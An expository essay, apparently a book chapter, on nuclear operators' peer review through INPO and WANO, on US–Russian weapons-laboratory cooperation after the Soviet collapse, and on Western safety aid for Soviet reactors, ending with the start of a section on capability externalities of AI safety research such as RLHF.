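A regulator can check whether a plant follows the rules, but people who run similar plants may be quicker to notice careless maintenance or a badly run control room. Since the early 1980s, American operators have sent experienced staff to inspect one another's plants and report in confidence, a practice the industry calls peer review. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) later extended peer review to nearly every country with nuclear power.

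### The American model

The President's Commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes this self-regulation in depth. Its title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst plant could ruin the business for all the companies. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

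The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. One third were permanent inspectors, one third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing and reviewing the report.

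INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the heads of the utilities in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Around 2010 there were 26 utility heads. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain the problem to the others on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

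These meetings keep chief executives interested in their nuclear plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that he always knew what was going on at the company's Cook nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. American plant owners insure against damage, decontamination costs and lost power through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but receive no copies. The insurer charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, no utility had ever tried.

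INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC. It notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants, and NRC inspectors can read its reports on site. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan recalled that INPO advised believing the worse rating when the two bodies disagreed about a plant.

INPO earned its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep on duty. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission treats the case as proof of INPO's power, but it also suggests that peer pressure worked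 much better once a regulator had closed the plant.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting plants rigorously enough.

### Operators from East and West

Chernobyl gave operators in other countries the same reason to cooperate, because an accident at a Soviet plant had damaged the prospects of companies that never had any contact with it. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026), the accident showed that "an event at one plant impacted every plant".

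Just over a year after the accident, senior executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all of them supported founding an international safety organisation. The organisation held its inaugural meeting in Moscow in 1989. Its first chairman was Walter Marshall, head of the utility that supplied most of Britain's electricity. Zack Pate, who had led INPO and chaired WANO from 1997, described these events to American regulators in the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002).

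WANO's members are operators rather than states. They can change how a plant works without negotiating a treaty, and keep in touch when their governments are not cooperating. In 2002, when the NRC was considering whether to resume its safety dialogue with India, the head of India's nuclear power company already sat on WANO's governing board and chaired its Tokyo centre. Iran joined the same year, while it was building its Bushehr plant. Pate told the NRC that WANO had no influence on whether Iran built the plant or which technology it chose. If a country was going to run a reactor for public use rather than for weapons, WANO wanted to help run it safely.

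The association is only partly separate from governments, because some of its largest members, including Russia's and China's, are state-owned. But an operator could join without its government having to endorse the policies of any other member's government.

In WANO's first two years, operating staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union visited plants in the West, and Western staff visited every former Soviet plant. According to the World Nuclear Association, many plants stayed in contact as partners afterwards.

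WANO works through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. Each centre has its own board. Members do not always join the nearest centre, since many prefer one with experience of their type of reactor. Romania, which runs Canadian reactors, and Slovenia, which has an American one, both chose Atlanta for this reason. In 2002 nearly all the Moscow centre's members ran Russian-designed reactors. The Atlanta centre shares a building with INPO, and American utilities take part in WANO through INPO.

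The regional centres made it easier to work across languages and cultures. They also tended to fill review teams with their own people, and Pate wanted the London office to push them to include more outsiders.

### How a peer review works

WANO added peer review after its first programmes were under way. It ran two pilot reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993, and the hosts' favourable reports slowly persuaded other members to volunteer. In 2002 Pate expected WANO to have reviewed every plant by 2005, but it reached that goal only at the end of 2009. Hosting a review has since become an obligation of membership, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

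A review starts months before the team arrives. EnergyLand's *Ростовская АЭС готовится к партнёрской проверке*, a Russian trade report from June 2026, describes preparations at the Rostov plant for a review planned for that autumn. Experts from the Moscow centre walked through the plant, inspected equipment, watched maintenance on one of the reactors and met staff and managers. They also looked at safety culture and technical documents. The two sides then signed a protocol that set the size of the team and a detailed work plan.

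Pate described the team that reviewed the Loviisa plant in Finland as typical. About nine of its 16 or so members came from the Moscow centre's region, including Russia, Ukraine, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Four or five came from Western European operators such as France's EDF, two from the Atlanta centre and one from Tokyo. The team worked in Russian, which about 12 members spoke, and interpreters helped the others. The final report was in English.

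WANO modelled its reviews closely on INPO's, so the team probably spends about two weeks on site. It compares what it sees with written performance objectives and criteria for each area of the plant's work. INPO's teams watch operations, maintenance and engineering, crews handling simulated accidents and, when possible, the reactor starting up or shutting down. INPO discourages its inspectors from merely checking compliance, because a plant can follow a procedure and still do the work badly.

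The team presents its findings to the plant at an exit meeting. The written report lists strengths and "areas for improvement", according to WANO's *Peer Review*. The operator has to correct the weaknesses. If it does not, WANO sends a follow-up team, writes special reports and can eventually confront the company's board.

Pate thought that about half the benefit of a peer review might come before the team arrived, when staff fixed problems they expected it to find. The reviewers can also learn from the visit. A maintenance manager who spends two weeks at a foreign plant can take home a better way of planning the work, without the plant having to publish anything.

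### Confidentiality

WANO keeps review results within its membership to encourage people to be open about their weak points, which is also why the IAEA and NEA restrict incident reports. A chief executive may also accept harsh criticism more readily from another chief executive in private than from a regulator in a public report.

WANO has no general rule requiring operators to show a report to their national regulator, but they may do so, and Pate believed that many, perhaps most, did.

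The governing board broke confidentiality once during Pate's early years as chairman. A team had found very troubling conditions at Unit 3 of the Chernobyl plant, which was still running after the 1986 accident. The board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and it informed safety representatives of the G7 countries. US Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president to encourage improvements. Pate called breaking confidentiality a difficult decision and expected such exceptions to be rare.

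As with the incident reports, the public cannot check whether an operator has dealt with a criticism. Even regulators may learn less than they need. When an NRC commissioner asked Pate about relations between regulators and operators in other countries, Pate said that some regulators lacked enough independence or authority, but would not name the countries. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) aims to suggest improvements to the reviews, but the European project that sponsored it marked it as confidential to the project's partners.

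The argument that confidentiality produces candour is plausible but hard to test without comparing confidential and public reviews at similar plants. It is also stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A worker's remark about a supervisor may need protection, but a plant could publish that it had corrected all the major problems reviewers found without discouraging anybody from speaking to the next review team.

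### Reforms after Fukushima

By the end of 2009, WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world, including Fukushima Daiichi. The reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and did not cover its design or location. A good review team could therefore have approved of the operators' work at Fukushima without asking whether the plant could withstand a large tsunami. Nine years before the accident, Pate had told the NRC that WANO took only a "minimal look" at design and should do more.

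Six days after the accident, WANO sent its members recommendations, and every plant except Fukushima replied in detail within two months. WANO said that the accident was not its failure but had exposed "gaps" in its work. In October 2011 its members unanimously approved a set of reforms:

| | Before | Approved in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Full WANO review | At least every six years | Every four years, with a follow-up visit in between |
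| Scope | Mainly operations | Also design upgrades and managing severe accidents |
| Failure to comply | Follow-up visits and pressure on the company's board | Sanctions as well |
| Staff | 0.3 per reactor | 0.8 per reactor |

The last change would mean increasing staff from roughly 130 to 350 for about 440 reactors. Members would have to pay much higher fees, although the World Nuclear Association put the fees at only about 5% of what a typical utility spends on insurance.

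WANO carried out several of the changes. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, an interview with WANO, confirms the four-year review cycle, with a follow-up after two years. WANO also began to review the head offices that control plants' budgets and staffing. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), every member had had at least one of these corporate reviews by 2018, and WANO required another every six years. In 2012 WANO opened an office in Hong Kong for teams that review new reactors before they start up, because most new reactors were being built in Asia. The first pre-startup reviews took place in 2004 at two plants in Ukraine (WANO, 2019).

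Ratings changed the most. In 2002 WANO rated a plant only if its operator asked, and operators in only about a quarter of the countries did. WANO now gives every plant a confidential numerical rating after its review, based on how its safety compares with the rest of the industry.

It is harder to tell how thoroughly teams now examine design, or whether WANO has ever imposed a sanction, because WANO would normally share that information only with its members. The reforms also took years, and WANO (2015) was still updating members on the progress of the post-Fukushima project four years after they had approved it.

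### Do the reviews improve safety?

Plants have improved a great deal since the reviews began. INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical American plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 it produced 91% and had no automatic shutdowns in a typical year, and workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

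WANO's figures show a similar improvement worldwide. WANO combines several performance indicators, such as unplanned losses of production and workers' radiation exposure, into one index. Between 1990 and 2001, the score of the lowest quarter of reactors rose from 42.5 to 78.9.

These trends are weak evidence that peer review caused the improvement. WANO established the programme only in about 1995, so it cannot explain much of the improvement before then. In the United States, the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had a strong financial reason to keep their plants running. The set of reactors in WANO's index also changed, growing from 373 in 1990 to 428 in 2001. Exchanging the indicators may have helped on its own, since Pate found that managers who saw their plant near the bottom worked to catch up and asked better plants for advice.

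Plants also report these numbers themselves. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, had found that foreign regulators suspected some operators of manipulating performance indicators. Pate replied that WANO had found errors but no sign of deliberate misreporting, and that review teams sometimes checked the data.

Some plants hosted their first review in the early 1990s and others waited until 2009, so researchers could have run a better test by comparing the two groups before and after. They would have needed each plant's review dates and results, which WANO shares only with its members. Even then, like the American survey of safety culture, the comparison would have covered minor failures and not severe accidents.

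### What WANO lacks

INPO can put much more pressure on a plant than WANO can. The table compares INPO around 2010 with WANO after the reforms.

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities in one country | About 115 operators in 34 countries |
| Staff per reactor | Nearly 4 | 0.8 planned |
| Full review | Every two years | Every four years |
| Regulator | The NRC | A different one in each country |
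| Insurance | A common insurer that uses the grades | No common insurer |

An American utility that ignores INPO has to answer to other chief executives every year, may pay more for insurance, and risks attention from a regulator with the power to close its plant. INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had solved particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. WANO deals with companies under different laws, and some of their regulators are weak. If one of these companies ignores a review, its regulator may not know or be able to act.

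WANO is also less able than INPO to help a struggling plant. INPO and its members regularly send staff to such plants. WANO had done this in Canada, but Pate admitted that it rarely did so elsewhere, because the helpers had to share the plant's language and culture.

Expelling a member would be a severe penalty, but it would cut the plant off from other operators' experience and probably make it more dangerous. The other members would still suffer if the plant had an accident.

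### The war in Ukraine

All Ukraine's nuclear plants had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989, but their ties to it had begun to loosen before the full-scale invasion. In February 2017 the Moscow and Paris centres reviewed Ukraine's Rivne plant together, the first joint review by two centres. In October 2019 the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, agreed that Paris would handle all its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

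Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and soon seized Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant. On 31 March, WANO's board moved Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre at the company's request. *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) lists the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant among them. The company that looks after the closed Chernobyl plant also moved to the Paris centre. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* gives the Moscow centre's failure to condemn Russia's actions as the final reason for leaving.

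The NEA had suspended Russia by May 2022, but WANO did not suspend or expel its Russian members. In October 2022 WANO's board resolved that nobody should interfere with operators' ability to work safely and that no member plant should become isolated from the industry (World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). The head of Russia's operator, Rosenergoatom, attended the 2024 general meeting in Abu Dhabi, the Russian state agency TASS reported. The Moscow centre was still organising reviews in 2026, including the one at Rostov.

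This policy follows from WANO's founding argument, since an accident at a Russian plant would harm operators elsewhere whatever they thought of the war. It also had a disadvantage for Ukraine. Energoatom's head had asked WANO's leaders to help stop what the company called nuclear terrorism, and Energoatom remained in the same organisation as the company that was helping to take over its plant.

Zaporizhzhia is a particularly difficult case for an association of operators because two companies claim to operate it. European regulators recognise only Energoatom as the licensee (World Nuclear News, *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*), and in March 2026 they again called Russia's seizure of the plant illegal (ENSREG and WENRA, *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations*). The other company, Russia's Rosenergoatom, appointed its own plant director in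 2022. Russia's regulator has since licensed two of the six reactors, and the state nuclear company planned to apply for the remaining licences by the end of 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*).

All six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant are shut down, but they still need electricity for cooling and other safety systems. Rostampour (2026) reports in *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* that the plant lost its outside power supply three times in the first eight days of August 2026 and had to rely on diesel generators. Reviewers could advise staff on maintaining the generators, but no operator could stop the fighting.

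WANO's practical work in Ukraine has focused on the plants that Energoatom still controls. At the end of 2025, Energoatom completed WANO-style self-evaluations at its South Ukraine, Rivne and Khmelnytskyi plants, and it planned to start closer performance monitoring at three plants in 2026, as far as martial law allowed (Energoatom (2026)). For information on Zaporizhzhia, WANO referred its members early in the war to the IAEA's public reports on Ukraine's plants. The IAEA has kept its own experts at the site.

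## US–Russian laboratory cooperation after the Soviet collapse

Unlike the operators in WANO, who were at most competitors, scientists at the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had spent their careers designing bombs for use against each other's countries. Yet within two years of the Soviet collapse in December 1991 they were running experiments together, and in 2000 they compared methods for taking warheads apart safely. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, collected participants' memories of this work in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). Toevs (2023), in *Adventures in Nuclear Risks Reduction*, traces the title to a leader of the Russian weapons complex, who said that the two countries' weapons scientists "were doomed to work on these things together". Participants wrote much of this history, so it probably favors the scientists over the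 officials who supervised them.

### Contacts before agreements

Some of the scientists had followed each other's work for decades. Max Fowler of Los Alamos first heard of Alexander Pavlovskii in 1965, when both were using explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. They did not meet until 1982, because the Soviet authorities kept Pavlovskii away from conferences in the West. Fowler learned only in 1989 that Pavlovskii worked at Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. By then the Americans had copied one of Pavlovskii's generators for the US Air Force. Pavlovskii later asked why they hadn't just ordered it, one American participant recalls in *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a discussion published in Los Alamos Science in 1996.

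US and Soviet weapons designers first worked together in 1988, on the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each country accused the other of cheating, so both sides measured the same two explosions, one in Nevada and one in Soviet Kazakhstan. They lowered a cable into a hole near each bomb and timed the shock wave as it travelled along the cable. Soviet specialists worried that the cables would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about the bomb, but they could hardly explain the worry without giving away the secret. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which they did not need for measuring the explosion. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons designer, describes this solution in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion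 on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a chapter of Hecker's book.

Over the next three years the Soviet scientists repeatedly proposed joint research. In September 1991 two of them brought an American physicist a proposal on nuclear fusion, already signed by the director of Arzamas-16, with a space for Hecker's signature. The Americans did not have permission to accept. Hecker later admitted that the Americans had been slow to stop thinking of the Soviet scientists mainly as a source of intelligence. The Soviet scientists also had practical motives, because their budgets were shrinking and they hoped that working with Los Alamos would impress their own government.

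Joe Pilat, another participant in the discussion, warned against reading too much into these early contacts. The friendships had existed for years without producing a joint project. Soviet scientists still worked within limits their government set, and Pilat thought official policy changed only after the failed coup of August 1991 and the collapse that followed.

The US government began to support cooperation when President George H. W. Bush became worried about a "brain drain", in which unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to other countries. Hecker (2017) recalls getting little support before then. On 16 December 1991 the US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked the directors of the American laboratories how to keep the scientists at home, and Hecker suggested asking the Russian directors. In February 1992 the heads of Arzamas-16 and of Chelyabinsk-70, the other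 Soviet weapons design centre, visited Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Moment Caught on Film Becomes Historic Photo*. Hecker and the Livermore director, John Nuckolls, made the return trip later that month. The third American weapons laboratory, Sandia, declined its invitation because its managers thought the political risk was too high.

### From basic science to nuclear material

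At first, Watkins allowed the laboratories to cooperate only on pure science. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contract in October 1992, for experiments with strong magnetic fields and pulses of electrical power. In late 1993, a Russian explosive generator arrived at Los Alamos for a joint experiment on superconductors, shipped by FedEx according to CISAC's *When science brought Americans and Russians together*.

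The more urgent problem was the plutonium and highly enriched uranium scattered across Russia, which a thief could sell to someone building a bomb. Protecting this material requires fences, alarms and radiation monitors at doorways. It also requires accounting, which means measuring the material regularly to check whether any is missing.

The two governments tried to negotiate this work themselves. In 1991 Congress had set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after its two sponsors, and about $10 million of this went to protecting nuclear material. Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 study based partly on interviews, reports that the talks went slowly. Three American departments had to agree on every position, which limited them to one serious exchange with the Russians every few months. Russian officials suspected American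 motives and did not want to admit that they had trouble controlling their material. In September 1993 the governments agreed to protect a production line at Elektrostal, near Moscow, for low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used to make a bomb. The agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site.

In April 1994 Charles Curtis, the new energy undersecretary, told Hecker to go ahead through the laboratories. Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, approved the idea after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker went to Arzamas-16 to sign six contracts.

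### Building 116

One of the first joint projects was at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, the civilian centre that also hosted the NEA's melt experiments. The institute's Building 116 held highly enriched uranium. For several years after the Cold War, only a decrepit chain-link fence and unarmed night watchmen stood between the building and the surrounding city.

American and Russian specialists planned the new system together and wrote the plan in both languages. Half the equipment in their demonstration was Russian and half American. By the end of 1994, they had largely finished work on Building 116 and begun a model system at Arzamas-16. Talmadge puts the cost of this early work at less than $2 million.

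In February 1995 the institute demonstrated the system to specialists from nuclear sites across Russia. Mikhailov then had the demonstration materials moved to the ministry and showed them to hundreds of Russian officials. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on Russia at the White House, said the Americans had given up approaching the ministry when it began approaching them. The American budget for protecting material grew from just over $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997.

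By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine sites, five of which Talmadge rates as highly significant because of the material they held. The governments' programme had added 17 sites, most of them much less important. Talmadge concludes that scientists got better results because they trusted each other and could make decisions quickly. But the difference between the sites partly reflects a division of work, since the laboratories dealt mainly with the weapons complex, where most of the important material was, and the governments' programme dealt mainly with civilian facilities. The speed of the first projects is better evidence for Talmadge's argument.

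### How the two sides kept their secrets

Joint projects began with a list of permitted topics. In late 1994, for instance, VNIIA, a Moscow institute that designs warhead components, proposed 54 topics to the Americans. It signed contracts for the first eight in February 1995. VNIIA's Arkady Brish also had permission to lecture at Sandia, but Mikhailov instructed him to explain the general approach and leave out the details.

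Security officials then had to decide what the scientists could say about each topic. Olga Vorontsova, of the institute at Arzamas-16, divided the information into what neither side could share, what only American and Russian specialists could discuss, and what anyone could see. The early workshops covered unclassified subjects, partly to show these officials that weapons scientists could talk without breaking the rules. The Russians also brought in their security service, the FSB, while a project was still being planned, which made a later veto less likely.

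Equipment could also keep information hidden, as the filter on the 1988 cables had. Later monitoring systems checked the condition of a warhead inside a closed container, so users did not have to look inside. But designing a container could itself require sensitive information. Sandia was developing one for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, and its designers had to know roughly how big the Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off.

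American visitors needed permission and escorts to enter the closed nuclear cities, and Russian law barred them from the most sensitive buildings. But the Americans had to show Congress that Russia was using the equipment as promised. In 1995 the laboratories agreed on a substitute for visits, which they called "assurances". Russian officials certified the work in writing, and the institutes supplied technical reports, photographs and video of the installed equipment. The Americans still depended on their partners' honesty, because a photograph could not show, for example, whether guards switched on a detector every morning.

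Hecker believes that the cooperation compromised neither country's national security information, though outsiders cannot check this. American laboratories held similar exchanges with China from 1994 until 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. Suspected espionage can end political support for such exchanges even if the exchanges leaked nothing.

### Warhead safety and security

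In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a private discussion about dismantling warheads. They said the work was on schedule but that some cooperation might help. The US government took months to respond, so in 1993 Sandia set aside $1 million of its own weapons budget to start a programme of workshops. By the end of September the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total.

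The formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), followed in December 1994 and took effect the next June. Its three working groups dealt with dismantlement, with protecting warheads in storage and transport, and with emergencies and sensitive information. An American and a Russian expert jointly led each group.

Explosives sometimes stick to other parts of a warhead, which makes it dangerous to take apart. At a workshop in Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) in June 2000, Livermore specialists explained that they dissolved them with a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians responded that the United States had "given us a gift". The Americans learned that Russian safety procedures for dismantling weapons were as strict as their own.

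The largest project tested a Russian system for monitoring warheads in their containers. Sandia had developed a similar system, so VNIIA and Sandia exchanged equipment and each tested the other's. At a research centre near St Petersburg, the Russian defence ministry then tested versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. According to VNIIA's Andrey Sviridov, the ministry later used some of the technology at its facilities.

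Some of the cooperation also helped the weapons programmes. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister, said at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable that joint work on computing and physics had helped the Russian scientists who maintained the country's nuclear weapons, though it produced nothing they could use directly in a warhead. American officials were stricter about hardware. The Russians believed the US energy secretary had promised them modern high-speed computers, which can simulate new warheads as well as the safety of ageing ones. The State and Commerce departments would not allow the sale, and the refusal caused resentment for years.

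### Western help for Soviet-designed power reactors

Western governments ran separate programmes to make Soviet-designed power reactors safer. After Chernobyl, they worried most about the remaining RBMK reactors and the oldest Soviet pressurised water reactors, which had no full containment and too little emergency cooling for a large pipe break. The G7 announced a joint effort in July 1992. The European Union and individual countries paid for much of the work directly, and others contributed to a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

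The donors supplied fire detectors and fire doors, backup power equipment, and displays that put a reactor's most important readings in one place. They also helped plants rewrite their emergency instructions. Under the old instructions, operators had to identify an accident before they could choose a response. Under the new ones, they responded to symptoms such as falling pressure, so a crew that misunderstood the cause, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, could still keep the core cool. American specialists trained local staff to write these instructions and supplied simulators for practising them.

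By 2000 the donors had committed nearly $2 billion, roughly a quarter of it from the United States. About 60 Soviet-designed reactors were in operation, so this averaged around $30 million per reactor, far too little to add a containment structure to one that lacked it.

Critics objected that the improvements would give governments an excuse to keep unsafe reactors running. GAO, which audits spending for the US Congress, raised the same concern in the 1990s. Donors tried to prevent this by asking governments to promise to close the riskiest reactors, with mixed results. Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000. Bulgaria closed its four oldest reactors by the end of 2006, and Lithuania closed its second and last RBMK in 2009, but the European Union had made these closures a condition of membership. Russia had no such incentive and extended the lives of its old reactors at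 Kola into the 2030s.

It is unclear whether the aid kept the Russian reactors open, because Russia paid for much of their modernisation itself. Electricity shortages were probably a stronger reason to keep old plants running. Armenia closed its only nuclear plant after an earthquake in 1988, then restarted one of the two reactors in 1995 after several winters with only a few hours of electricity a day. A country that short of electricity would often have run its old reactors whether or not they were improved. The critics' argument that aid prolonged the use of old reactors was stronger where a government could afford to replace them.

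### Permissive action links and Jeffrey Ding's argument

The United States had shared nuclear safety ideas with its Soviet rival long before 1992. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, coded locks inside nuclear weapons that keep anyone without the code from arming them, for American weapons based in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue officer might otherwise have used one. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American approach to preventing accidental and unauthorised use in a public speech in Michigan, partly for a Soviet audience.

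The first locks were fairly simple, and an engineer who had heard the idea could design one without seeing an American example. Later versions were built deep into the warhead and disabled it after too many wrong codes. Sharing their details would have revealed how a country's warheads worked and perhaps how to get around the lock.

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer* uses this difference to explain nuclear safety assistance. Ding argues that when two rivals both want to prevent an accident, agreement between their leaders is enough for them to share simple safety technologies, but not complex ones. Complex technologies depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working together and can't easily write down. Passing it on takes long contact between scientists, who must trust each other enough to discuss their problems.

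The Russian case supports much of this argument. Protecting material at a nuclear site was complex, since each building needed its own design and the staff had to keep using it. The monitoring systems also needed months of testing in both countries. The governments' talks produced little in two years, while scientists who already knew each other set up working systems in months. One American recalled that the Russian director of Arzamas-16 paused before signing the first of these contracts, as if weighing the personal risk.

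The advice about the solvent was about as simple as technical advice can be, and the Russians understood it at once. Yet the Americans did not give it until seven and a half years after the Russians first asked for help with dismantlement, because neither side would discuss the subject without a formal agreement and considerable trust. A technology's complexity may therefore matter less than how much the partners must reveal about their own weapons to discuss it.

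Trust alone was also not enough. Fowler and Pavlovskii trusted each other in 1989 but had no permission to work together. Russian institutes needed the money too, and VNIIA's former director, Yuri Barmakov, said that even small contracts were a great help at first. The cooperation declined in the early 2000s even though many of the same people still trusted each other.

### Disputes over access, scope and liability

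The larger budgets of the mid-1990s brought more supervision. In 1995 the two governments decided to write a joint report on nuclear material for their presidents. American officials insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plan to work at Russia's four warhead assembly plants, which each held thousands or tens of thousands of kilograms of weapons material. The Russian scientists had not yet persuaded their government to accept the plan, and it struck the plan out when it saw the draft. The governments never finished the report, and the laboratories needed until the winter of 1997–98 to recover a written agreement based on assurances.

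In 2005, Talmadge found that after 13 years and more than $1 billion, less than half the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union was adequately secured. Talmadge blamed growing bureaucratic control on both sides rather than a shortage of easy sites, since the scientists had begun with some of the most sensitive ones. But Presidents Bush and Putin agreed at Bratislava that year to finish nearly all the planned upgrades by the end of 2008, and the programme largely met the deadline, which suggests that leaders could also speed up the work.

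The warhead exchange ran into different trouble. In 2000 the governments renewed it for five years and added dismantlement in deliberately vague terms. More American laboratories joined, and new projects dealt with how inspectors might confirm that a country had destroyed a warhead. These projects required details that the Russian authorities did not want to discuss. In 2003 officials told Russian scientists to sign no new contracts. Several Sandia participants thought their own side had overloaded an agreement that had worked because it was narrow.

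The agreement expired in 2005. The next year the Americans proposed two extra documents, one on intellectual property and the other on liability if American work or equipment contributed to an accident in Russia. The talks dragged on, and in 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, head of the state nuclear company Rosatom, proposed a separate agreement for basic and applied research instead. The laboratories finished their remaining warhead projects by 2009.

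### The end of the cooperation

The two countries signed the research agreement in September 2013 but hardly used it. After Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, the United States suspended scientific and civilian nuclear cooperation while offering to continue work on security. Russia wanted the opposite. In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of the 2016 book, Hecker (2023) complains that each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour. Both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting. In December 2014 Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help protecting material at most of its nuclear sites and would pay for the work itself.

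In October 2016 Russia suspended an agreement that required Russia and the United States each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Two days later it suspended the 2013 research agreement and ended joint studies on converting Russian research reactors to safer fuel. Relations worsened sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the NEA suspended Russia that year. Russia formally abandoned the plutonium agreement in October 2025, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The laboratory programmes do not appear to have resumed. American and Russian specialists can still meet through the IAEA, and plant operators through WANO.

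### What survived

Hecker points out that none of the disasters feared in the early 1990s had happened by 2016. Nobody had stolen or sold a Russian nuclear weapon, thieves had taken very little material, and few scientists had sold their knowledge abroad. The cooperation probably helped, but so did Russia's economic recovery and tighter state control after 2000. The benefit is clearest at places like Building 116, which had little more than a fence to keep out thieves in 1993.

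Russia kept the fences, detectors and transport containers when the Americans left. Its specialists still know how to dissolve stuck explosives, and power plant operators can keep using the rewritten emergency instructions. Mixing Russian and American equipment early on may also have helped, because a site can maintain Russian detectors without ordering parts from the United States. But sensors wear out and guards become careless. Before 2014, American specialists could ask how a system was performing and offer money to repair it. Now they rely on Russian statements and whatever intelligence agencies can find out.

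The methods for confirming that a warhead had been dismantled needed the most trust, because each country would have had to let the other observe part of the process. Both sides spent years developing the methods in dozens of workshops and projects. Paul White of Los Alamos said the governments never used them in practice and that they remained "on the shelf".

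## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research in AI

American and Russian weapons scientists worked from lists of permitted topics, and officials on both sides could usually tell when a project came too close to bomb design. AI researchers would find such a list much harder to write, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful as well. A gain in what an AI system can do that comes as a by-product of safety research is called a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to judging how research affects the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The guide includes a short form that researchers can add to a paper to explain how their work might affect this risk.

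A developer working alone may welcome a capability externality, meaning a gain in capability that results from safety research. Such gains worry people who think AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. They also complicate sharing safety methods with a rival, who could use the methods solely to build a stronger model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The raw model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written.

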